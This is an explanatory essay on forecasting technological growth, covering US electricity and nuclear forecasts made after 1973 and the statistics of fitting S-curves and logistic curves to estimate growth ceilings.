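A US Air Force SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set the jet speed record in July 1976, at 2,193 mph (3,530 km/h), and the record still stands. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to ramjets reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h, after which nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

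The first half of that explanation is wrong. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress the incoming air. The SR-71 had turbojets, which do have compressors, although at high speed they sent part of the air around the core and worked partly like ramjets. Its pilots had to keep the air entering the compressor below 427 °C. At the record speed, about Mach 3.3, the heating formula gives roughly 420 °C, so the aircraft was close to its engines' limit. True ramjets can go faster. The X-7, an uncrewed American test vehicle, exceeded Mach 4 on ramjet power in the 1950s. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached Mach 9.6 with a scramjet, a relative of the ramjet in which the air stays supersonic as the fuel burns.

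The second half is accurate. Satellites could photograph the same places without risking a pilot, and the Air Force first retired the SR-71 in 1990 largely because of its cost.

Crewed spaceflight speeds also stopped rising before they reached a physical limit. Apollo 10 reached its top speed while falling back to Earth from the Moon, and a crew would need a more distant destination to go much faster. May (2024), in *Space Trends*, blames the lack of progress on weak political motivation after the end of the rivalry that had led to Apollo's funding. Uncrewed spacecraft kept getting faster, and in December 2024 NASA's Parker Solar Probe passed the Sun at about 430,000 mph.

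### What to ask of an envelope

A forecaster should first ask whether a successor already works, at least in a laboratory. In 1939 a forecaster with access to military secrets could have pointed to jet engines that had been running on test benches since 1937. Stine admitted in 1961 that he did not know how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, but he took the curve as evidence that a breakthrough was coming. When nobody can name a successor, the only reason to extend the envelope curve is Ayres's argument from inertia, and a forecaster should allow for a long gap before the next technology arrives.

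A working successor also needs funding. After the 1948 finding, it took seven years for the US government to agree to pay for a satellite. Funding that depends on rivalry or prestige can disappear within one budget, as Boeing's did in 1971. The forecaster should then work out what users would gain, in the units they care about. For passengers, those are hours saved per trip and the ticket price, which a chart of speed doesn't show.

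Supersonic airliners in 2026 do better on the first question than on the others. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator past Mach 1 in January 2025, and NASA's X-59, shaped to soften its sonic boom, first flew that October. In June 2025 the US president ordered regulators to lift the country's ban on supersonic flight over land. Governments paid for Concorde, but private investors are now providing the money. Boom has yet to fly its planned airliner, Overture, which is meant to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. That is slower than Concorde flew in 1976, but it would save just under three hours between London and New York.

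## Asking what drives the growth: energy demand

Passenger speed stopped rising because customers would not pay for more of it. Growth in US electricity use also slowed, dropping sharply after 1973 and averaging about 2.6% a year for the rest of the century. Electricity had seemed a safer trend to extend because Americans had bought more of it almost every year for decades. In a 1975 survey of reactor sites, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, put the growth at around 7% a year, which doubles electricity use about every ten years. Utilities ordered power stations expecting that rate to continue.

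Few forecasters expected this. According to Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, forecasters had come to believe firmly that electricity use in mature industrial countries would grow by 7% to 8% a year until at least 2000. That belief depended on energy prices rising no faster than other prices.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

Many forecasters chose 2000 as their end point because it was a round number. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares those forecasts of total US energy use with actual use, which was 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Dupree and West wrote the last official forecast before the oil embargo of October 1973, and Dupree revised it in 1975. The research institute Resources for the Future published an early forecast, and the economists Hudson and Jorgenson published a later one.

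| Forecast | Published | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium case | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

Dupree and West had simply assumed growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades.

The forecasts of nuclear power were much worse. In February 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published four cases for nuclear capacity in 2000: 850, 1,090, 1,200 and 1,400 gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Actual capacity was 98 gigawatts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Even the lowest case, which allowed for high energy prices, strong conservation and continuing construction delays, was almost nine times the actual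 figure.

That case assumed total electricity demand of about 7 trillion kilowatt-hours, but actual generation was 3.8 trillion. Overestimating demand therefore explains a factor of about 1.8 in the nuclear forecast's error. The remaining factor of almost five came mainly from expecting utilities to choose nuclear plants for most of their new capacity.

Some people published low figures. In 1974 the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project described a future in which prices and government policy encouraged efficiency. It projected 49 or 180 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, depending on how far the country restricted nuclear power. Actual capacity fell between the two. The NRC thought the United States was unlikely to follow that path.

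The physicist Amory Lovins came closest on total energy. In his "soft path" of 1976, he argued that the country could live well on much less energy, and his total for 2000 was almost exactly right. But he expected no nuclear power by then and a quarter of the supply from renewables, which provided 7%. His curve was also falling by 2000, while actual use was rising. In a survey that Craig and colleagues reproduce, energy experts who favoured nuclear power and growth gave his analysis the lowest possible grade, an E, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−.

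An accurate total can also come from errors that cancel. The 1963 forecast by Resources for the Future was about right for 1980 because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and more slowly after the embargo, but the errors no longer cancelled by 2000.

### What had produced the growth

Electricity use equals population times economic output per person times electricity used per dollar of output. Its growth rate is approximately the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

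| Growth per year | 1960–73 | 1973–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Output per person, after inflation | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Electricity per dollar of output | 2.8% | −0.5% |
| Electricity sales | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Slower economic growth explains part of the change, but electricity per dollar of output explains about 70% of it.

That ratio had been rising partly because electricity was getting cheaper. An average kilowatt-hour cost 1.8 cents in 1960 and 1.7 cents in 1970, while prices in general rose by about 30%. Utilities were building larger, more efficient plants, and they cut the fuel burned per kilowatt-hour by almost a quarter during the 1950s. Electricity was also clean and convenient. Families bought refrigerators, clothes dryers and air conditioners, and businesses found new uses for it in lighting, automation and heating.

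After the embargo, the price of crude oil quadrupled within months. The NRC reported that average electricity prices had risen 35% by late 1974. By 1982 electricity cost an average of 6.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 50% more than in 1970 after adjusting for inflation.

Efficiency improved too, partly because governments began to require it. A typical new refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1970s and about 500 by 2001. Some markets were filling up. Air conditioning reached homes in California's Sacramento valley in the 1960s, and nearly all of them had it by the late 1970s. Heavy industry shrank relative to the rest of the economy. US steel output peaked in 1973 and had halved by 1982.

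A careful forecaster could have predicted some of this. The fuel needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell by only 3% between 1960 and 1965, and not at all between 1965 and 1970. One of the main causes of falling prices had therefore ended several years before the embargo, while sales were still growing by 7% a year.

### A logistic curve or a break?

We can test whether electricity sales followed a logistic curve by fitting one to the figures for 1950, 1960 and 1970, which were 291, 688 and 1,392 billion kilowatt-hours. Only one logistic curve passes through all three, and it has a ceiling of about 3,500 billion kilowatt-hours.

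| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1960–70 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 1970–73 | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| 1973–80 | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 1980–90 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2000–10 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

For 2000, this logistic curve gives 3,270 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 5% below the actual 3,421 billion. Extending 7% annual growth from 1970 gives 10,600 billion, about three times the actual figure. A forecaster who had drawn the logistic curve in 1970 would have predicted demand in 2000 more accurately than nearly everyone else.

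She would also have been lucky in her choice of years. If she had used 1960, 1965 and 1970 instead, she would have found no ceiling, because growth was faster in the second half of the 1960s than in the first. The curve also gets the timing of the slowdown wrong. Actual growth stayed near 7% until 1973 and then fell by more than half, whereas the curve slows gradually throughout. It is too low in 1973 and too high in 1980, and actual sales had passed its ceiling by 2010.

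The timing fits a break caused by the price shock much better. But growth did not recover when electricity became cheap again, as it should have if price had been the only cause. In the early 1990s, NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, noted that the real price was lower than thirty years before, yet utilities were forecasting growth of only 2% a year. People who had bought efficient refrigerators because of high prices did not replace them with wasteful ones when prices fell, and the new efficiency standards stayed in force. Growth later fell below 1% a year, according to government figures reported by Utility Dive, without another price shock of that size. The best description is a sudden break in 1973, followed by a slow decline caused partly by saturation and efficiency.

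### How slowly the forecasts came down

Utilities published a joint ten-year forecast every year through the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, noted that the forecasts since 1974 had been too high and that NERC had lowered its projected growth rate each year. On one chart, the forecasts spread out like a fan, each less steep than the one before. The table compares some of the forecasts NREL collected with the growth in sales that followed.

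| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year, next ten years | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The industry took about ten years after the embargo to get the growth rate right. It then kept cutting its forecasts, and they became slightly too low. An article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly later accused NERC of consistently underestimating growth, though a letter to the magazine objected that the article had ignored the effect of weather on peak demand.

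A long run of revisions in the same direction is a warning. If forecasters use everything they know, their next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. The forecast growth rate fell eight times in a row between 1977 and 1985. If the direction of each revision were a fair coin toss, the chance of eight straight falls would be 1 in 256.

The early forecasters had some reason to think the old trend was coming back, since sales grew by 6% in 1976 and 5% in 1977. Many experts also expected the shortage of oil and gas to push customers towards electricity. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors to an unexpected economic slowdown and to forecasters who either thought high electricity prices would not last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

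Official forecasts of nuclear capacity came down in the same way. *Expansion Potential for Existing Nuclear Power Station Sites* (Cope and Bauman, 1977) listed the successive estimates by the AEC and by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's research in 1975. In 1979 the GAO, Congress's auditor, added a case based on the government's expectations before the Three Mile Island reactor accident that March.

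| Forecast | Nuclear capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| AEC, 1974 | 850 to 1,400 |
| ERDA, 1975 | 625 to 1,250 |
| ERDA, latest estimate by 1977 | 380 to 620 |
| GAO case, 1979 | 340 |
| Actual | 98 |

Forecasters had been much quicker to raise their estimates. Goodman and Krymm collected forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980, which rose from 40 gigawatts in a 1962 forecast to 151 in one from 1971. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, so the 1962 forecast was the most accurate. Forecasters raised their estimates because utilities were ordering many reactors. According to Resources, utilities planned 30 nuclear plants in nine and a half months of 1967. But the orders were themselves based on forecasts of demand, so they gave little independent evidence.

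### What the error cost

A nuclear plant took eight years or more to plan and build, so utilities had to order one long before they knew whether they would need it. A utility that plans for growth of 7% a year and gets 3% has 36% too much capacity after eight years. In April 1975 utilities told the government that summer peak demand would reach 674 gigawatts in 1984, but it reached only about 450.

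US utilities eventually cancelled about 120 reactors, nearly half of all they had ever ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. Weak demand was one reason. Construction costs and interest rates had also soared, and regulators demanded expensive changes after Three Mile Island. But stronger demand would have given utilities more reason to finish their plants and more sales over which to spread the cost.

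The best-known casualty of such forecasts was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest. It set out to build five reactors in the 1970s, when the region's planners expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years. The estimated cost of the five rose from about $4 billion to almost $24 billion. The group abandoned two of them in January 1982 and eventually finished only one. Dozens of local utilities had promised to pay for the two abandoned in 1982 whether or not they ever ran, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had no authority to make that promise. The next month the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest municipal default in US history.

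### Forecasting the drivers

A forecaster in 1973 could have treated electricity use as the product of population, output per person, and electricity per dollar of output. Suppose she had correctly guessed that population would grow by about 1.1% a year and output per person by about 2%. If electricity per dollar of output kept rising by 2.8% a year, sales in 2000 would be about 8,300 billion kilowatt-hours. If it stopped rising, they would be about 3,900 billion, much closer to the actual 3,421 billion. Most of her uncertainty was therefore about electricity per dollar of output, and she should have spent most of her effort on forecasting it.

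She could have broken that driver down by use. Electricity for home air conditioning, for example, is the number of homes, times the share that have it, times the consumption of each unit. The share cannot go far above 100%. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission reasoned this way about the Sacramento valley and correctly concluded that growth in electricity use was likely to slow. The electrical engineer Chauncey Starr did not apply such a limit. He assumed that the share of US energy used to make electricity would keep growing by 2.6% a year, which gave 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%, and his trend would have passed 100% in about 2027.

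Naming the drivers does not guarantee a good forecast. Hudson and Jorgenson's energy prices for 2000 were about right, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work that reran forecasts of this type and found that they matched actual consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models had left out much of the improvement in technology. A review of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 also found that statistical models of the drivers did no better than extrapolation and judgment. A forecaster needs to know how each driver affects energy use, and past data may not show how people will react to a price they have never faced.

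The list of drivers can also be incomplete. Few forecasters in 2015 would have included AI data centres, which are now helping to push US electricity use up again. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil held that long-range energy forecasting had always failed, according to *Energy Futures*, a review of one of his books in Issues in Science and Technology. He wrote, "We should abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts," and preferred to think through contingencies. The record supports him on single numbers, but a utility must still decide whether to order a plant. It can work from a range of forecasts and prefer small plants that it can build quickly or cancel cheaply.

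A forecaster can also decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. From 1950 to 1973, US electricity sales grew by an average of at least 5% a year over every three-year period. A utility planner in 1973 could have made a rule that if growth averaged less than 5% over the next three years, the utility would use that average as its new forecast and order no more plants until growth recovered. From 1973 to 1976, sales grew by 2.7% a year. The rule would have lowered the forecast from 7% to 2.7% early in 1977, and sales grew by about 2.5% a year over the following decade. NERC's 1977 forecast was 5.7%, and its forecast did not fall below 3% until 1983.

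It is easy to pick a good rule in hindsight, and this one could have been wrong if the recession of 1974 and 1975 had been the only cause of the slowdown. The utility would then have delayed some orders by a year or two, with spare capacity to cover the gap. By the NRC's figures, US utilities had 35% more capacity than peak demand in the summer of 1974, when most aimed for a margin of 20% to 25%.

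## What early data can and cannot reveal about the ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve to US electricity sales gave a ceiling with one choice of three years and no ceiling with another. When a small change in the data changes the result this much, the forecaster should ask whether the data contain any information about the ceiling.

### Growth that hides its ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, treat the logistic curve as one member of a large family. They write growth as

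y′ = k × H(y) × y

where y is the level and k is the growth rate at the start. H(y), the damping function, is the share of that starting rate that remains when the quantity has reached level y. It equals 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. Every S-curve that starts out exponentially corresponds to some choice of H. For the logistic curve, H is the straight line 1 − y/L, but a forecaster often has no particular reason to expect a straight line.

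A curve with delayed braking, like the one in the first section, has a different damping function:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The "min" is the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and the equation becomes the exponential y′ = ky, which does not contain L. Above half the ceiling, the equation becomes y′ = 2k(1 − y/L)y, the upper half of a logistic curve with twice the original growth rate.

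Suppose a quantity has grown along such a curve to a level of 1. Ceilings of 2, 20 and 2,000 would all have produced the same history, so a forecaster could not tell which is right even with infinitely many perfect measurements. She would know only that the ceiling is at least 2. She could not predict the inflection point either, because on this curve it comes just as growth begins to slow.

Clock speeds slowed in roughly this way, and Sandberg and colleagues describe how the spread of a product could slow the same way. Marketing scholars divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. All the early data come from the first two groups. If the majority behaves differently, those data contain no information about the inflection point or the ceiling.

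The same paper simulates two epidemics, each in a population split into a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). The epidemics differ in how many people in each group are immune and how long infected people take to become infectious. Their case counts match for 18 days and then diverge widely. Anyone forecasting from the first 18 days of case counts should have made the same forecast for both.

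### Perfect data and noisy data

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the available data and prior knowledge determine it well enough.

The curve with the delayed slowdown fails the structural test below half its ceiling, because no amount of data from that range can reveal the ceiling. The forecaster needs later data or outside knowledge. The logistic curve passes, because three exact measurements determine its three unknowns (the growth rate, the ceiling and the timing). In practice, though, small measurement errors can make the estimates badly wrong.

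With measurements at three equally spaced dates, a short formula gives the ceiling. Let a, b and c be 1 divided by the first, second and third level. Then

1/L = (ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b)

Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the true levels are about 1.22, 3.57 and 10. The forecaster measures the first two exactly but makes an error in the third.

| Third measurement | Error | Error in estimated growth rate | Estimated ceiling |
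|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | −5% | +2.7% | 46 |
| 9.7 | −3% | +1.6% | 59 |
| 10.0 | none | none | 100 |
| 10.3 | +3% | −1.5% | 295 |
| 10.5 | +5% | −2.4% | no ceiling |

A 3% error in one number can put the estimated ceiling at 59 or at 295, and a 5% error can leave the estimate with no ceiling. These errors barely change the estimated growth rate.

Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing the logistic formula because it always has a ceiling to estimate yields only "spurious certainty". If the early data contain little information about the ceiling, a precise estimate must come mostly from the formula.

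### Why early data fix the growth rate

Fisher information measures how much a set of observations can tell us about a parameter. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each observation contributes

(change in the predicted level per unit change in the parameter)² / σ²

and the contributions add up. An observation whose predicted value would be the same under any ceiling adds nothing to the information about the ceiling.

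The next table applies this to the first section's worked example, in which a quantity follows a logistic curve from one thousandth of its ceiling. It shows how much the predicted level rises if the growth rate or the ceiling is 1% higher.

| Share of ceiling reached | Effect of a 1% higher growth rate | Effect of a 1% higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.3% | +0.01% |
| 10% | +4.2% | +0.1% |
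| 50% | +3.5% | +0.5% |
| 90% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| 99% | +0.1% | +1.0% |

Sandberg and colleagues cite Daly and colleagues, who found that in a similar growth model, early data were sensitive to the growth rate and almost insensitive to the ceiling. This pattern reversed once the curve had passed its inflection point.

The formula squares these effects, which magnifies the differences in information between measurements. If errors are proportional to the level, one measurement at half the ceiling contains roughly as much information about the ceiling as 25 measurements at a tenth of it. If errors have a constant absolute size, the equivalent number is more than 600.

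With several unknowns, Fisher information becomes a matrix, which also records how similar the effects of changing different parameters are. Early in the curve, they are very similar. Wagenvoort plotted how well a logistic curve fits simulated data for different combinations of ceiling and inflection date. With data up to about 10% of the ceiling, a long line of combinations fitted almost equally well, from a low ceiling with an early inflection to a high ceiling with a late one. One combination was clearly best when the data reached about 75%. Measuring the early part of the curve more often reduces the scatter of the estimates, but he found that it cannot make up for the lack of later data.

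### Five noisy points

Sandberg and colleagues tried to measure how much outside knowledge helps. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. They sampled it at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior (a distribution expressing the forecaster's beliefs before seeing any data) and reweights each possibility by how well it fits the data. Their prior gave equal weight to every ceiling from 0 to 2, every growth rate from 0 to 4 and every inflection date from −4 to 4. They repeated this 500 times with fresh noise. The average ceiling estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they fixed it at its true value.

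The prior for the ceiling is centred on 1, the correct value, so a forecaster who ignored all five data points would have estimated exactly 1 every time and beaten both averages. The averages' closeness to 1 is therefore weak evidence that data stopping at 27% of the ceiling can reveal it.

The five points contain very little information about the ceiling. The first three true levels are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than the noise. A pure exponential with the correct growth rate and no ceiling can pass within 0.017 of all five true levels, about a third of the noise. Data like these can rule out very low ceilings, but they can hardly distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 100. The estimates stayed below 2 because the prior did not allow anything higher. If the prior had run from 0 to 10, the average estimate would probably have been near 5, even with the growth rate known.

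Knowing the growth rate removed a bias. When the rate is unknown, steep curves that level off just above the last point also fit the data, and they lower the average estimate. But a real forecaster has one sample, not 500 to average, and knowing the rate probably did not make a typical single estimate more accurate. If the standard deviations in the paper (0.14 and 0.19) describe the spread of the estimates across repetitions, as seems likely, the root-mean-square error was about 0.18 with the rate unknown and 0.19 with it known.

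### Why the inflection always seems to be now

Fitted S-curves tend to put the inflection point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve to another of their simulated epidemics as new cases came in, and the estimated inflection date kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection arrived, at about time 20. Peak-oil forecasts moved in much the same way for decades. In July 2020, Wang and colleagues predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

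A logistic fit can locate a ceiling only if growth appears to have slowed, and noise can create that appearance if the last few readings happen to be low. On a logistic curve, when the percentage growth rate has fallen by 20% from its early value, the ceiling is five times the current level. When it has fallen by half, the ceiling is twice the current level and the curve is at its inflection point. If the last readings happen to be high, the fit gives a very distant ceiling or none, and a forecaster who wanted an S-curve may well discard it.

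Another cause is having only the current level to judge the ceiling by. Someone in that position might reasonably suppose that the chance of the ceiling being more than x times the current level is 1/x. The ceiling is then as likely to be above twice the current level as below it, so "twice" becomes the natural guess. But a quantity following an S-curve is near the bottom or the top most of the time, so it is usually far from half its ceiling. In the first section's worked example, the quantity takes almost 17 years to reach 25% of its ceiling and only about six more to reach 75%.

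Sandberg and colleagues suggest using the bias by treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. If the curve is logistic, an estimate of twice the current level must be a lower bound, because the level before the inflection is less than half the ceiling. They also treat the estimated inflection date as a lower bound, though the forecaster learns from this only that the inflection may still be ahead.

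The bound fails when growth stops abruptly. At the end of 2002, twice the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip was 6.2 GHz, which the company did not reach until 2024.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the shape of the slowdown, since a logistic fit assumes that H falls linearly with y. If growth slows early, with H = 1 − √(y/L), the growth rate has already fallen by 20% at 4% of the ceiling. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve then concludes that the ceiling is five times the current level when it is really 25 times, so her estimate is a lower bound. If growth slows late, with H = 1 − (y/L)², the growth rate has fallen by only 25% at half the ceiling, and the same forecaster expects a ceiling of four times the current level instead of two.

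Sandberg and colleagues state this rule in reverse, saying that the fit gives a lower bound on the ceiling if growth slows late and an upper bound if it slows early. Late slowing can give a lower bound if noise hides the slowdown completely and the fit defaults to a ceiling of twice the current level. But when the forecaster can measure the slowdown accurately, the two examples show the opposite.

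### How much of the curve is enough

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data that Modis carried out with Alain Debecker. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. In 2007 Modis quoted the same margin with 95% confidence.

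Needing half the curve is a demanding condition because it means waiting until the inflection point. The 10% condition is also demanding because, as Modis explains, it covers every departure from the underlying growth curve, whether caused by real events or measurement errors. For example, the number of Nobel prizes awarded in each year of the Second World War is known, but the gaps still count as large fluctuations. The simulated data were also generated from a logistic curve, so the margin doesn't include the risk that the real curve has another shape.

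Modis thinks that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. His remedy is to fit the data several times with different weights and keep the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied that this was within the expected error.

Wagenvoort measured the bias at much earlier stages. He simulated logistic growth with 50 yearly observations and noise of about 10%, and repeated each case 10,000 times (1,000 for the corrected version). The table shows the results when the data stop at 5% of the true ceiling, which is 1.

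| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fit designed for this kind of noise | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Ordinary non-linear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| First method with a bootstrap correction | about 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 |

The low bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. It was milder than the rule of "twice the current level" implies. An estimate of 0.4 is still eight times the current level, and the median fit put the inflection seven years ahead when it was ten. So the low bias seems general, but its size depends on the noise and the method.

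The correction works because early data do fix the growth rate and the amount of noise:

1. Fit the real data, and keep the estimated growth rate and noise.
2. Simulate many curves with those values and a ceiling chosen in advance, and cut them off at different stages.
3. Fit the simulated curves, and work out how far the estimated ceiling falls short at each stage.
4. Find the stage at which the simulated fits put the inflection as far from the last observation as the real fit does, and divide the real estimate by the shortfall factor for that stage.

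The correction assumes that the real quantity follows the same formula as the simulations, and it cannot recover a ceiling if the data show no sign of one. It also becomes less effective as noise grows. With twice as much noise and data covering only 1% to 5% of the curve, the median corrected estimate was only 0.3 to 0.8 of the true ceiling. Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar power, where he estimated the noise at about five times the level in his main simulations. The corrected curve reaches over 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024, but he presents this as a demonstration of the method, not a firm forecast.

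### What outside knowledge adds

Other technologies can supply some of what the data lack. Wagenvoort and three co-authors fitted S-curves to his 120 growth histories and found that one shape suited nearly all of them:

H(y) = 1 − (y/L)^(2/3)

This curve slows earlier than a logistic curve. At 10% of the ceiling, its growth rate has already fallen by 22%, compared with 10% on a logistic curve. The larger early slowdown is easier to detect, but a forecaster who assumes the curve is logistic will put the ceiling at less than half its true height.

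They then forecast the growth of past technologies, using the common shape and priors based on the range of growth rates and noise in the historical record. Forecasts that started when a technology had reached 5% of its final level were typically within a factor of two of what happened, even decades ahead. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough data by that point for the test.

A forecaster today should expect to do somewhat worse. The collection contains only technologies that reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings, so it favours successes, and the common shape came from the same histories used for testing. The 5% point was also identified in hindsight, whereas a forecaster in the middle of the growth doesn't know whether the technology is at 5% or 50% of its ceiling.

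They estimate with 90% probability that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 7 to more than 300 times the current level. For wind power, whose growth has begun to slow, they estimate 12% to 63% of the ceiling.

*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring such ranges by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, so a score of 1 means a tenfold range. The range for solar's ceiling scores about 1.7 and wind's about 0.7. Karami and colleagues caution that a narrow range may still miss the true value more often than it should. Wagenvoort and colleagues found that problem in their historical tests and widened their solar and wind forecasts to allow for it.

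Knowing the growth rate from another source moderately improves the estimate of the ceiling. In the example with three measurements, a 3% error in the last one put the ceiling at 59 or 295, depending on the error's direction. If the forecaster already knows the growth rate, the same error gives 68 or 178. Wagenvoort likewise found that his correction still worked with twice the noise if he supplied the true growth rate and noise level instead of estimating them.

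An independently known ceiling helps much more with the timing. Suppose the forecaster in that example knows that the ceiling is 100. The true inflection is 3.17 early doubling times away, and a 3% error in the last measurement changes her estimate to 3.12 or 3.22. Without knowing the ceiling, she would get anything from 2.3 to 4.9. She still has to guess the curve's shape, but a wrong guess has a limited effect. Even if growth stayed exponential all the way to half the ceiling, the inflection would come after 2.3 doubling times instead of 3.17. When the ceiling is known, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* similarly recommends drawing the pure exponential first, then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it.

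Knowledge about the ceiling has to be accurate, however. An epidemic usually stops before it has infected everyone, so the size of the population gives only an upper bound. In a population that mixes at random, new infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of people have caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each patient infects at the start. That share is 50% if R₀ is 2 and 67% if it is 3, and early in an epidemic nobody knows R₀ precisely.

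Tátrai and Várallyay, who fitted logistic curves to Covid-19 cases in 2020, suggested that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that their estimated ceilings were far too low. A forecaster whose own fit puts the ceiling too low can believe that the level has passed a third of the true ceiling when it is still far below that.

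## Tests for slowing growth, step by step

A forecaster needs to know whether growth has slowed before trusting an estimated ceiling. Ecologists have a similar problem with animal populations, and Brook and Bradshaw (2006) write that no single best test has emerged. The procedure below therefore combines several checks.

In this simulated example, the true level follows a logistic curve from near 20 toward a ceiling of 1,000, with an early growth rate of 0.405, or a factor of 1.5 a year. Each reading has a random proportional error with a standard deviation of about 10%, generated from the decimals of pi. The forecaster sees only the readings, which stop at 43% of the ceiling.

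| Year | True level | Reading | Growth rate since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17.6 | – |
| 1 | 29 | 26.3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 43 | 49.7 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 63 | 65.8 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 92 | 88.6 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 132 | 149 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 186 | 202 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 255 | 243 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 339 | 329 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 435 | 431 | 0.27 |

### Step 1: Plot logarithms and compute growth rates

The growth rate in the last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each reading to the one before. Wheeler (1986), in *Focusing on the Growth Rate of Technological Adoption*, argued that growth rates are a more sensitive measure of a trend than levels. They are also noisier, because each one contains the errors of two readings. The error in each growth rate here is about 0.14, a third of the true early growth rate.

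Growth rates averaged over several years are steadier because the errors in the intermediate readings cancel. Growth averaged 0.43 over the first five years and 0.27 over the last four. On a logarithmic plot, the readings bend slightly below a straight line towards the end.

### Step 2: Plot the growth rate against the level

If growth is exponential, the points scatter around a flat line. If it is logistic, they scatter around a falling straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling. A third possibility is the Gompertz curve, for which

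y′/y = c × ln(L/y)

Here c is a constant, and the growth rate falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the level. A Gompertz curve slows earlier than a logistic one and reaches its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling.

Both belong to a family named after the botanist F. J. Richards:

y′/y = k(1 − (y/L)^ν)

This is the logistic equation when ν = 1, and the curve approaches the Gompertz shape as ν approaches zero. Wagenvoort and his co-authors found a common shape in historical technologies, with ν = 2/3.

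In the example, a straight line fitted to the growth rates against the level reaches zero at a level of about 740. A line fitted against the logarithm of the level reaches zero at about 8,700, a ceiling about twelve times as high. The two lines explain 27% and 31% of the variation in growth rates, respectively, so the plot gives little reason to prefer either. The plot also doesn't rule out a flat line, which would mean exponential growth, because the slope of the first line is only 1.6 times its standard error.

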